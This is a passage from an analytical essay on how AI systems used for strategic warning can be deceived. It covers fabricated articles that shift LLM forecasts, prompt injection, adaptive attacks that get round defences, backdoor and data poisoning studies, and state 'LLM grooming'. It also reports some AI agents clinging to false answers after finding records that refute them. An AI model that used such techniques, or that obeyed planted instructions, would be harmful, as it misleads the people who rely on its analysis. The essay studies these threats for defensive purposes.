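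Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested the task most like strategic warning, which is estimating the probability of a future event from the news. They used 500 forecasting questions with known answers and a collection of 17.4 million news articles, to which they added AI-written articles meant to push each forecast in a chosen direction. When the attack pushed forecasts upwards, one article moved 56% of those that had been below 50% to above it, five articles moved 74%, and ten moved 89%. The cryptocurrency company Tether did not become insolvent in 2025, but five invented articles raised the estimated probability that it would from 15% to 95%.

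Deception did not cause all of that movement. Running the same forecast twice moved about 12% of forecasts across the line by chance, and adding five balanced articles moved 30% upwards. The lies therefore account for about 44 of the 74 percentage points. The forecasters also ran on small models and were inaccurate even without an attack. The events in question happened 15% of the time, and someone who answered "15%" to every question would have beaten every forecaster. A stronger model might resist better, although *DRNOISE* gives little reason to expect that.

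The most worrying result is that forecasts moved by about 21 percentage points whether Lu and Zhang labelled the same articles as coming from major news agencies, obscure websites or the outlets most common in the collection. The model in effect ignored how likely a source is to publish such a story when it is false, the half of the likelihood ratio that people also tend to forget.

### Instructions hidden in documents

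A forged report works only if the model treats it as evidence, whereas prompt injection works by getting the model to follow instructions planted in a document. This can happen because a language model receives its operator's orders and the documents it reads as one stream of text. A planted sentence might tell the model to leave a certain unit out of its summary, or to treat a certain source as reliable. It can be hidden where a human reader would never see it, such as in a file's hidden data, and the rest of the document can be accurate.

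Planting instructions for an AI model is riskier for the deceiver than planting false facts. A false fact might be an honest mistake, but an instruction addressed to a model has hardly any innocent explanation, so a service that finds one learns that someone is trying to manipulate its software. Operators can also limit the damage by restricting what the model can do after it reads outside material. Attackers can combine the two methods. *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) paired invented evidence with instructions to use it. GPT-5.4's safeguards reduced the effect without eliminating it, and a detector with a safety policy written for this attack caught 81% of cases. Filtering out every hidden instruction would not remove the false documents in *DRNOISE*, because they contain none.

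### Defences and how forgers get round them

Detection tools look for traces that an image generator leaves in a picture. One of them, ImageWhisperer, rated a fake image of burning Qatari oil fields as likely AI-generated with 73% confidence, but DW warns that such tools also flag genuine pictures. DW has received about 140,000 agency images a day in 2026, so a detector that wrongly flagged only 1% of genuine pictures would flag about 1,400 a day. If ten of that day's pictures were fake and the detector caught eight, about one in 176 flagged pictures would be fake.

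Watermarks produce fewer false alarms, and one exposed the Tehran Times picture as a fake. But a watermark helps only if the forger's generator adds one and it remains detectable. A newspaper that wants quick propaganda may not bother to avoid watermarks, but an intelligence service preparing a single important forgery surely would.

For text, Lu and Zhang measured three defences and then changed the attack to get round each one:

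| Defence | Forecasts moved at first | Change in the attack | Forecasts moved afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only the 2,000 most frequent publishers | 14% | Put an accepted publisher's name on the articles | 77% |
| Make a separate forecast from each article and take the middle one | 18%, with one planted article | Plant five articles | 52% |
| Remove articles whose wording is suspiciously predictable | The filter removed every planted article | Generate less predictable wording | 67% |

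The first two starting figures are close to what chance produces, so each defence worked until the attacker responded. Taking the middle forecast still helped against five articles, which moved 74% without it. A forecaster that kept only the most relevant articles became more accurate in normal use but easier to deceive. The attacker had written the planted articles for the question, so they scored as more relevant than real news.

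Lu and Zhang conclude that publishers' names are useless if they can be forged. A signed provenance record is meant to prevent such forgery. The camera or publisher uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If a single pixel changes, the check fails. Signatures from the satellite companies would have exposed the false MizarVision account and any picture altered after its release. Lu and Zhang recommend signed news feeds but did not test them, so the table has no figure for them.

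A forger can get around a digital signature without breaking the cryptography. A rival who has taken over an official's account may be able to sign with that official's key. A supplier can sign a forgery in good faith, as Abaca Press might have done with SalamPix's pictures. A genuine photograph of a dummy bomber can also carry a valid signature. Much of the best evidence from a crisis will be unsigned, because it comes from people filming on whatever phone they have. A system that ignored unsigned material would discard their videos along with the fakes, making it easier for a rival to hide real preparations.

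Wan and colleagues propose a defence in which a second model writes a note on what a piece of evidence seems designed to make the reader believe, for instance through selective quotation. The main model reads this note as a warning before it reads the evidence. The method does not depend on proving a document false. It reduced belief in the false claims by 8.4% to 40.9%, depending on the models involved. On the hardest claims, GPT-5's belief score fell from 3.91 to 2.81 with the best note-writing model, still well above the 1.94 it gave with no evidence.

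That best checker was GPT-4.1, the model that had written the fakes. With GPT-5 as its own checker, the score fell only to 3.37, and with the open model Qwen2.5-72B, to 3.51. A real defender usually won't know which model the forger used, so the weaker results are the better guide. The forger could also add the checker to the rehearsal and keep rewriting until the checker's warnings became mild.

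It is also unclear whether the second model detects deception at all. As evidence that it can, Wan and colleagues report that GPT-5 recognised about 99% of the fabricated items as directly or indirectly supporting the false claim, but genuine evidence supports claims too. They did not report how the warnings affect belief in true claims. If a genuine report of a missile alert drew the same kind of warning, the defence would reduce false alarms but lead the system to miss more real threats. A test that mixed real and planted reports would show whether the warnings distinguish between them.

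Lu and Zhang suggest that forecasting systems should express more uncertainty when their sources disagree, instead of settling on the middle figure. This is sensible against deception meant to make a system confident in a false conclusion. But a rival that wants the system to be uncertain could easily achieve this by planting a few reports that contradict the accurate ones.

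## Poisoned training data and reference sources

Unlike a forged report, which misleads an AI analyst about one event, data poisoning can corrupt the background knowledge it uses to interpret every event. In the bomber example, that knowledge helps set the prior. Suppose a model is trained on poisoned text in which a certain government never strikes first, and it therefore puts the chance of an attack at 0.5% instead of 2%. The disappearance of the bombers, with its likelihood ratio of 40, then raises the estimate to about 17% instead of 45%. The photograph is genuine, so checking it would not reveal the poisoning.

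### How the attacks work

Language models learn in two main stages. In pretraining, software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that it gets better at predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the public web. In post-training, developers use a much smaller set of examples to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Nothing in the model records which document taught it what, so developers can't simply delete one document's influence afterwards.

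An attacker floods the training data by publishing the same claim on many websites in different wordings. Web crawlers copy the pages into archives, which developers filter and use for training. If enough copies pass the filters and little other text contradicts them, the model may later output the claim as common knowledge, without a source.

A hidden trigger, also called a backdoor, can work with far fewer documents. The attacker writes training examples in which a rare phrase always comes before an unwanted behaviour, and the model learns to connect the two. The model behaves normally until the phrase appears in its input, so ordinary tests are likely to miss the problem. The attacker then has to get the phrase into that input at the right moment.

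In retrieval poisoning, the attacker adds a false page to the sources the model consults, or edits a real one, without changing the model itself. The system's search returns that page, and the model relies on it in its answer.

### What 250 documents can do

The best-known experiment on hidden triggers is reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. A poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared in its input, then produce gibberish.

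The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on all four model sizes, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that share would have been about 260 million tokens (words and word fragments), whereas the 250 documents contained about 420,000.

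Two other triggers followed the same pattern. One made a model switch from English to German. The other, planted in post-training, made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Its success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

Gibberish disables the system without deceiving anyone, because the analyst can see that something is wrong. It is also easy to teach, since the model produces the same kind of nonsense whatever the surrounding text is about. To create a false sense of calm, the attacker would need the model to recognise reports about one particular rival, play down the signs of attack, give plausible reasons, and stick to them when an officer asks follow-up questions. The study did not test anything like this. Anthropic says in its account of the study that earlier work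 had already found more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code, harder to plant than gibberish.

Attackers might find it easier to give a model a slant than to teach it a whole line of argument. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which as few as 100 poisoned post-training examples made the model T5 treat chosen words as negative. A model that interpreted every report about one country slightly more negatively could push an assessment towards a false alarm without inventing any facts. However, T5 is much older than the models in Maven, and giving a word a negative connotation is far simpler than judging a crisis.

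The study also didn't test whether triggers planted in pretraining survive realistic post-training, and earlier research on this is inconclusive. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching trigger. The study's largest model was small by current standards, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether 250 documents would be enough for bigger ones. Anthropic also thinks the attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into the training data, rather than the number of documents needed, because someone who could guarantee a place for one web page could simply make the page longer.

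### The Pravda network and Common Crawl

Russia may already be trying to poison AI training data on a large scale. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish propaganda in many languages, put out 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). The articles attract few human readers, and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, concluded that the network's main purpose was to influence AI models. Researchers call this "LLM grooming", where LLM stands for large language model.

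The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training, for the network's articles. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release contains roughly two billion items. These page counts aren't comparable to the 250 documents in the trigger experiment, which all taught one association that nothing else in the training data contradicted, whereas the Pravda articles make thousands of different claims, many of which compete with ordinary news.

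DFRLab then tested whether Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had absorbed propaganda by giving it the first sentence of a known article and checking whether it continued with the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. It did the same with a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Common Crawl had archived the RT article at least 17 times in 2023.

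The researchers couldn't run a meaningful test on Pravda articles because the network published most of them after the model's training data ended in December 2023. The model did not reproduce material from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Most of the text from a group of pro-Chinese sites never reached Common Crawl's archive, because the sites load it with a script that the crawler doesn't run.

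The audit therefore shows that Pravda articles are in an archive from which models may learn, but not that any model has learned from them. Mark Ginsberg blurs this distinction in Breaking Defense's *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, where he lists Pravda among the material and then writes that a major model reproduced "this content". Even a model that can complete RT's story from its first sentence may answer correctly when someone asks whether the laboratories existed.

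### How much the material changes answers

In *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time in an early NewsGuard test.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute this. They put 13 questions to four chatbots and collected 416 answers, of which 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited Pravda questioned the claim or presented it as disputed. Almost all the citations were in answers to narrow questions about details that only Pravda had covered. They blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever exists. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of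 questions and for counting answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

The two explanations can both be right, as an article on the Russia-focused site Riddle argues, because propaganda works best where nothing else has been written. A state can also look for these data voids and fill them deliberately. Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids may be artificial.

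More recent tests show how much the results depend on the questions asked. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a group that rates news sites for disinformation risk, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only about subjects that pro-Kremlin sites cover and mainstream media don't. According to GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), about 70% of each model's answers repeated the contested or false claim, though many of these named the source or added a warning. Mistral presented the claim as true in about 34% of all its answers, and Claude in about 20%.

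One of GDI's questions, whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, was close to situation assessment. Russia's defence ministry had announced the village's capture, but according to GDI, Russia had not taken it. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral was asked eight times, and its answers ranged from a plain yes to a statement that no evidence supported the claim.

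In a July 2026 study by the British think tank Demos, about one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported or amplified claims from a sanctioned Russian propaganda organisation, according to InternetUA. Another 31% used the claims without mentioning where they came from, and 52% rejected them outright.

*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers that four AI assistants gave about Latvia's 2026 election. Sources that hostile states own or influence were cited in 34.6% of answers in Russian, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network made up only 1% of these citations, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. These citations were most common on well-documented subjects, a pattern that data voids can't explain. The paper attributes them mainly to the way the assistants choose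 sources, because their share did not rise as the election approached. The answers were generally factual, but they seldom identified the sources as state-linked.

For ordinary users, the low figures are probably the better guide. An intelligence service is in a worse position because it asks the kind of narrow question that AI systems answer badly in these tests, such as whether a certain regiment left a certain base yesterday. It also has good reason to search in the rival's language.

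All four chatbots in Alyukov's study could search the web, as could the models GDI and the Latvian researchers tested, so the results are better evidence about web search than about training. The best evidence on training comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). In total, 1.64% of documents in the Chinese-language part of an open training dataset closely matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions.

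Waight and colleagues then trained an older open model, Llama 2 13B, further on state-scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. The model had seen little Chinese before, so the articles made up a larger share of its Chinese training text than they would for a current model. But newer models still appear to absorb such text. Messing, a co-author of the paper, found that they complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates than the models in the original study.

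Waight and colleagues think that states have so far caused this shift in tone mostly without intending to. Such a shift could also change a model's prior assumptions about a state. A model that has learned one government's account of itself as peaceful might describe that government's dispersal of bombers as defensive, and no sentence in its summary would be false.

### What a deceiver can use in a crisis

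Training attacks take months at least and often years, because someone has to publish the text, a crawler has to find it, a developer has to train and release a model, and the rival's military has to adopt that model. The attacker therefore has to choose a false claim or trigger before knowing what the crisis will be about.

A trigger planted in training data may never work. It has to get through the developer's filters, survive post-training, and be in the model the rival is using when the crisis comes, and that model has to encounter the trigger phrase in time. If each of these four things has an independent 50% chance of happening, the attack works about 6% of the time. The Pentagon replaced the language model in Maven within months in 2026, which would have removed any trigger specific to the old model. An attacker also can't easily check whether a trigger works inside a classified system,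 or remove it if relations improve.

Flooding suits a long rivalry better than a single crisis. It can affect every model that learns from the same archive, and the attacker can spread a general claim, such as that a certain province has always belonged to it, without guessing the date or the trigger phrase. The attacker could benefit if its rival is then slow to see a seizure of the province as aggression, but the claim would do little to hide a particular troop movement.

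Lookup sources can change within hours. A system that searches the live web can find a false page as soon as a search engine lists it. A crisis also creates data voids, because nobody has yet written anything reliable about an event that began an hour ago, so the first government to publish an account may supply most of what the search returns. Governments also enlarge these voids by restricting information. Ginsberg mentions Iran's internet shutdown in January 2026, Israel's limits on reporters' access to Gaza, and American pressure on satellite companies to publish fewer images.

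Planting false claims in reference works is slower but gives them more credibility. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia articles often cited Pravda sites as sources. A system that gives an encyclopedia more weight than an unknown website could therefore accept a claim from the encyclopedia without detecting its original source. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text used in training data.

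The records that matter most in the bomber example, such as the regiment's past exercises, are more likely to be kept in a closed store. An attacker would have to break in, recruit someone inside or corrupt a supplier. Breaking in is possible. *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* (Bernstein, 2026) describes a reported breach of Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud-computing platform. There is no public sign that the intruders altered any data, but editing a few dates in an exercise calendar would be more precise and harder to detect than publishing 40,000 propaganda articles.

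### The proposal to poison rivals first

In a June 2025 article for the Lieber Institute at West Point, Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues that the United States should covertly poison its adversaries' military AI. The operations would fall under Title 50, the part of US law on war and national defence, which requires the president to approve covert action and notify Congress. They could begin in peacetime, so that the damage was done before a war started.

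Conti thinks the most effective method, though also the riskiest, would be to recruit or insert a person with access to the rival's laboratory, contractor or data store. That fits the evidence above, since getting text into the right dataset is harder than writing it. He expects that the rival's software would misidentify equipment or terrain more often, and that its officers would trust the software less and fall back on slower human methods. He cautions that poisoning would make mistakes more likely but wouldn't guarantee them.

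He also accepts several objections. Rivals could do the same, and he considers the United States particularly exposed because it relies on open, commercial and foreign data. If a poisoned system killed civilians, its owner might blame the United States. Poisoning could also erode trust in AI everywhere. He believes protecting American troops justifies these risks if the operations have proper legal and ethical oversight.

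He proposes to limit civilian harm by aiming only at military systems and designing triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. This is plausible for a closed dataset of tank photographs, but much less so for shared data, because hospitals, banks and allied governments may use models trained on the same text. Bresnick and Probasco warn that treating data corruption as a military strategy could have profound implications for civilians who depend on data. Even a precise attack on a military classifier could endanger civilians nearby, since a model that has learned to misidentify American vehicles may also mistake other things for them.

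The proposal makes more sense for a war than for a crisis. Conti counts "operational miscalculation" by the enemy, including delays, misfires and overcorrections, as a benefit. In a war, such errors may save American lives, for example when an enemy battery fires at the wrong place. In a crisis, Washington would usually want its rival to see that no American attack was coming, and it could not undo poisoning it had carried out two years earlier.

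### Defences

Developers can leave known propaganda out of the training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers removed the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions, and DFRLab recommends auditing archives such as Common Crawl for the same purpose. Blocking a list of known sites is easy, but it misses propaganda that appears elsewhere. In the Chinese dataset that Waight and colleagues examined, only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, and the rest had spread across the web.

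Blocking sites when a model searches the web has a similar weakness. When GDI had Claude search with 191 sites excluded, the number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. But the number that agreed with the false claim barely changed, with 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. That difference could be chance with so few answers, but the test provides no evidence that blocking the sites made the answers more accurate.

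According to Ginsberg, the Pentagon said in March 2026 that it was exploring training on classified data, which is harder for outsiders to reach. But a military that adds classified training to a commercial model still inherits whatever the model learned from the public web. A single disloyal contractor might also be able to poison the classified data, since Souly and colleagues found that in post-training, surrounding a fixed number of poisoned examples with more clean ones did little to weaken the attack. Secrecy would keep most attackers away from the data, but also outside researchers who might notice something wrong.

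Source tracking works much better for documents a system looks up than for its training data. A system can record which documents it used for an answer and when each one last changed. An intelligence service could also keep a copy of its reference library from before the crisis and compare it with the current version, which would expose an edited exercise calendar within minutes. The software has to record the sources itself instead of relying on the model's citations, since GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web in a way that produced no citations. For training data, a full record would let developers find and remove a poisoned document before training the next model, but it wouldn't show which document caused a particular answer.

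Finding a hidden trigger in a finished model is harder. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. Inspection helps if the defender knows what to look for. Gibberish is obvious once it appears, but only someone who already has a better judgement about a rival can recognise a slanted one. Comparing models from several developers could reveal a slant in one model, but not a slant that all the models learned from the same archive. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, warns that the growing complexity of military AI makes interference harder to tell from ordinary failure.

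DFRLab describes full retraining as the only cure for a poisoned model. That is probably too pessimistic for triggers, which weakened slowly and unevenly when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text. Neither remedy would be quick enough for a week-long crisis. Operators can block a false page or restore an old file the same afternoon, but if they suspect the model itself, they have to switch to another model or give the work back to human analysts.

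## Human staffs and AI compared at detecting deception

Giving a suspect model's work back to human analysts makes sense only if they are harder to fool than the model, and their record is not encouraging. The few tests comparing people with software suggest that neither is clearly better at recognising deception, although software is better at keeping track of a lot of evidence at once.

### The human record

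Barton Whaley, an American scholar of deception, collected 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception from 1914 to 1968. According to Heuer's summary, deception succeeded in 91% of the cases in which someone tried it, and 79% of the cases exploited something the victim already believed. None of the attackers kept their plans completely secret, and the victims failed to protect themselves despite having some more or less specific warning every time.

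The 91% success rate is probably too high, because failed deceptions are easy to miss. If the defender sees through the story, the attacker may call off the operation, leaving historians little to write about. If a collection like Whaley's contained 91 successes and 9 failures, and historians had overlooked four out of every five failures, there would really have been 45 failures, and the success rate would be 67%. Nobody knows how many failures are missing. The analysts in these cases also worked before computers did much of the reading, and often during wars. But even 67% would be a poor result for the defenders, so an AI analyst could be quite easy to deceive and still do no worse than the people it replaced.

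Heuer, a former CIA officer, explains the record by how analysts receive evidence. They usually first see a problem when the information is vague, and leaders want an interpretation within two or three days. Analysts fill the gaps with expectations about how the country normally behaves. That first impression is hard to change. In one experiment he cites, people who had first seen a blurred picture had more trouble recognising it even when it became clearer.

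New information then arrives in small pieces, each too weak to overturn the first judgement and easy to fit into it. By then the analyst has put the judgement in writing, and both the analyst and the organisation have a stake in it. Heuer therefore thinks it is far easier to strengthen a target's existing belief than to change it. His most extreme example comes from the Second World War, when British intelligence tried to discredit one of the German agents it had turned, so that the Germans would trust the others more. The Germans went on believing the agent was loyal, however blatantly he misbehaved.

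Extra sensors don't necessarily make deception easier to detect. The research Heuer describes found that more information generally made people much more confident without making them more accurate. He thought better technical collection had helped American intelligence answer narrow factual questions but had done little to improve estimates of another government's intentions. This weakens Brose's argument about "one giant sensor" if people still interpret the data, but it doesn't show whether software would interpret the extra data any better.

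### October 1973

The day before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, Israeli military intelligence still rated war unlikely. Heuer attributes this to an assumption that the Arab states would not attack until they had enough air power to control the skies. Egypt reinforced the assumption by presenting its build-up near the Suez Canal as an exercise. Israel had also raised its readiness that spring, at considerable expense, for an attack that didn't come.

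Some of the evidence did not fit an exercise, such as the Soviet Union flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria on 4 and 5 October. In a study of surprise attacks that Heuer discusses, Abraham Ben-Zvi found that Israeli analysts discounted such indicators because of what they already believed. He found the same pattern before Pearl Harbor, the German invasion of the Soviet Union, China's entry into the Korean War, and China's attack on India in 1962.

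American analysts missed the 1973 attack too. Their own later review found that they had hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's, in "assembly line fashion", without going back over everything they had accumulated. To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose analysts put the chance of war at 1%, and six signs arrive over six days, each three times as likely before a war as at other times. An analyst who considers each sign separately raises the estimate to about 3%, dismisses the sign, and starts again from 1% the next day, whereas one who combines all six reaches 88%.

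Software that kept a running total would have the advantage of avoiding the daily reset. But the 88% is right only if the signs are independent. An exercise also brings troops, vehicles and radio traffic to the front, so most of the six signs might have been nearly as likely without a war. The program would have had to account for this and still give full weight to the departing families. It would also have needed a sensible starting estimate. If it had been trained on Israeli intelligence reports about Egypt, that estimate would presumably have reflected their assumption about air power.

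Ben-Zvi recommended giving more weight to current indicators and less to long-held assumptions. Heuer objected that Ben-Zvi had not counted the times when analysts were right to ignore alarming signs, and that the advice would produce more false alarms. Israeli military intelligence raised a false alarm of this kind in November 1977, when President Anwar Sadat of Egypt announced that he wanted to visit Jerusalem. It estimated that the offer was most likely a deception to cover preparations for an attack, but the offer was genuine. Four years earlier, the same service had dismissed a real threat. The later error may not have been a reaction to the earlier one, but together they suggest that a service can become more suspicious without becoming better at recognising deception.

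### Software against staffs in RAID

A fair comparison would give a program and a human staff the same reports about an enemy trying to mislead them both. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, came close to this in a programme called RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making), which ran from 2004 to 2008. RAID's software, which was not a language model, estimated where enemy fighters were, what they would do next and whether they were bluffing. One part searched through possible moves and countermoves, and another looked for deception, partly by weighing what the enemy would give up to attempt a trick against what it would gain if the trick worked.

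Ownby and Kott (2006), in *Reading the Mind of the Enemy*, describe the first two experiments, held in 2005. They were two-hour simulated battles in a square kilometre of a city. A "Blue" commander led 18 infantry teams and five armoured vehicles against 20 "Red" insurgent teams controlled by five experienced wargamers. The commander fought each battle twice, several days apart, once with advice from RAID and once with advice from a staff of four, two experts in operations and two in intelligence. The Red players did not know whether RAID or the staff was advising the commander, and in interviews afterwards they could not tell.

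Red knowingly attempted nine feints. RAID identified four and the human staff three, a difference too small to mean anything, as Ownby and Kott acknowledge. It is also unclear how many of the nine each adviser faced. If both faced all nine, each missed more than half, but both did considerably better if the feints were divided between RAID's battles and the staff's. Ownby and Kott also did not report how often either adviser saw a feint that wasn't there, which matters because a program that called every movement a feint would have caught all nine.

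Both sides could see every unit on the map, so Red could hide only its intentions. This resembles the central problem in a crisis, when everyone can see that the bombers have moved but people disagree about why.

RAID did better on other tasks. On average, its predictions of where Red's teams would go were about half as far off as the staff's. It also identified demoralised Red teams 10 to 15 minutes sooner. In one battle it labelled a team on Blue's flank "cowardly", so the commander did not reinforce that flank, and the team never attacked. RAID was right, but an enemy who knew how it reached that conclusion could have ordered a team to act timidly and then attack. In the second experiment's nine pairs of battles, Blue's average score was 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff. Ownby and Kott put the statistical significance of that gap at 81%, below the 95% that researchers usually require.

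In later RAID experiments, Blue began each battle knowing the positions of only 20–25% of Red's force, and the retired officers who commanded Red were free to use concealment, ambushes and tricks. Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, compared RAID's maps of Red's positions with the staff's. They drew a circle around each estimated position and enlarged the circles until half of Red's real positions fell inside them, so a smaller circle meant a better estimate. The radius was 76 metres or less for 60% of RAID's estimates, and 115 metres or less for 60% of the staff's. About 34% of RAID's estimates and 10% of the staff's were accurate to within 50 metres.

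This is the best direct evidence that software can beat people against an opponent who is hiding. It is weaker evidence about deception, because the experiment measured distance and did not record whether either adviser recognised a trick. The measure also excludes the half of Red's force that each map placed worst, as Kott and Milks point out, so it could miss a successful deception about just one hidden team. The staff may also have been at a disadvantage, because they had to stop roughly every 15 minutes to enter their estimates, while the software recorded its own automatically.

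Kott and Milks compared RAID with a staff because an accuracy figure on its own mixes up the quality of the software with the skill of the deceiver. A program can look good simply because its opponent was clumsy. If *S* is the real situation, *S*′ the program's estimate and *S*″ the staff's estimate from the same reports, they ask how large this probability is:

P(|*S* − *S*′| < |*S* − *S*″|)

One way to compare a program with a human staff is to estimate the chance that the program's error is smaller than the staff's. Most tests of language models on planted documents include no equivalent measure. Wan and colleagues used human judges in the MisBelief experiment, but the judges and the models answered different questions, so the experiment doesn't provide one either.

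RAID succeeded in a narrow setting, where it had a detailed map of the city, models of both sides' weapons and a short list of possible missions. Nobody can give a situation-assessment system a comparable list of another government's possible intentions.

### People and models judging lies

Psychologists have spent decades testing how well people recognise lies, and more recently have given software the same kind of task. These tests use far more examples than RAID's nine feints, but the lies are mostly about hotels, friends and cheating at games.

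Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, pooled results from 3,653 text classifiers built over 25 years. The classifiers were right 74.4% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Earlier reviews found that people, including professionals, often do no better than chance when they rely on their own judgement. People who follow a structured method, such as scoring a statement on the kinds of detail it contains, reach about 70%. More advanced AI has not been more accurate than simpler methods. After adjusting for differences between studies, Loconte and colleagues estimated an accuracy of about 79% for large language models and 80% for much simpler statistical methods.

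Even the 74.4% figure may overstate the software's accuracy. Only about an eighth of the studies used statements whose truth could be fully verified, and researchers had tested only about a quarter of the classifiers on data from a different source. The classifiers also did badly when truthful statements far outnumbered deceptive ones, or the reverse. When nine out of ten statements were of the same kind, they averaged 83.6% accuracy, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 90%. An intelligence service has this problem if most of the reports it receives are genuine.

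A service also has few labelled examples of foreign governments' lies on which to train a classifier. It would more likely use a general-purpose language model, and such models do worse. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 700 true and false statements taken from hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating. The models were right in 54.6% of 39,200 judgements, about the same rate as people in earlier research. No people took part in this experiment, and none of the four models is among the strongest now available.

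The models called 58.3% of the statements true. If half the statements were lies, these figures imply that the models labelled 46% of the lies as deceptive, but also 37% of the truths. The label is only about 1.25 times as likely for a lie as for a truth. An analyst who thought there was a 10% chance that a rival had planted a report should raise that to 12% after such a model called it deceptive. If the label came from a trained classifier that was right 74.4% of the time about both lies and truths, the figure would be 24%.

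Markowitz and Levine also gave the models seven theories of how to recognise lies. Models given the theory that liars avoid details others could check called only 32% of statements true, while those given the theory that people are mostly honest and mostly believe each other called 88% true. Accuracy stayed between 51% and 59% for all seven theories, and letting the models search the theorists' own writings made no difference. The theories changed how suspicious the models were but did little to help them tell lies from truths. Heuer said something similar about telling human analysts to be more alert.

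In an earlier study that Markowitz and Levine summarise, people and three older models were about equally accurate at detecting lies. The models judged almost every statement truthful, even when the researchers worded the question to encourage suspicion. Deceivers can also use AI. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model was better than people at rewording lies to get past an automated detector.

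These results give little reason to expect software to recognise a lie from its wording, but an intelligence staff seldom has to rely on wording alone. Levine's own theory is that people detect lies best through outside evidence and confessions, and the tests provided neither. If an intercepted order mentions trucks, for example, a staff that doubts the order can look for them.

Apparently, no published test has compared a professional intelligence staff with a current language model on the same planted evidence. Claims that AI is easier or harder to deceive than a human staff therefore rest on comparisons between different tasks. A useful test would count the genuine reports that the staff and the model each rejected, as well as the planted ones they each accepted.

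### Whose errors are they?

People and models both tend to accept what fits their existing beliefs, as Israeli analysts did in 1973 and the models did in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. Both also neglect how likely a source would be to make a claim if the claim were false. A deceiver who exploits these habits can use the same story on the software and on the officers who read its output.

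Discredited evidence can keep influencing both human analysts and language models. Heuer describes an experiment in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and received made-up scores. Even after the researchers explained that the scores meant nothing, people who had received high ones still thought they were good at the task. An intelligence officer who learns that an agent was working for the enemy may likewise keep the beliefs that the agent's reports created. Language models can also hold on to a false answer after finding records that refute it, as some AI agents did in *DRNOISE*. But an operator can delete a forged document and run the model again from the beginning, which nobody can do with an analyst. This works only if the system hasn't copied the forgery's contents into summaries that it will read again.

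People make other mistakes because they care about the outcome. They may believe that a rival is bluffing because they dread a war, or defend an old estimate because they signed it. Pressure from leaders can do more damage than either. In March 1941 Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, sent Stalin a detailed account of German preparations for an invasion, but concluded that talk of war that spring was probably British or German disinformation, which was what Stalin wanted to hear.

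Human attention is also limited. After the RAID experiments, participants said that the software kept track of every enemy team and, unlike the staff, was not distracted by a single dramatic event. A noisy diversion may therefore work less well against a program, unless the program gives too much weight to the noisiest sensor.

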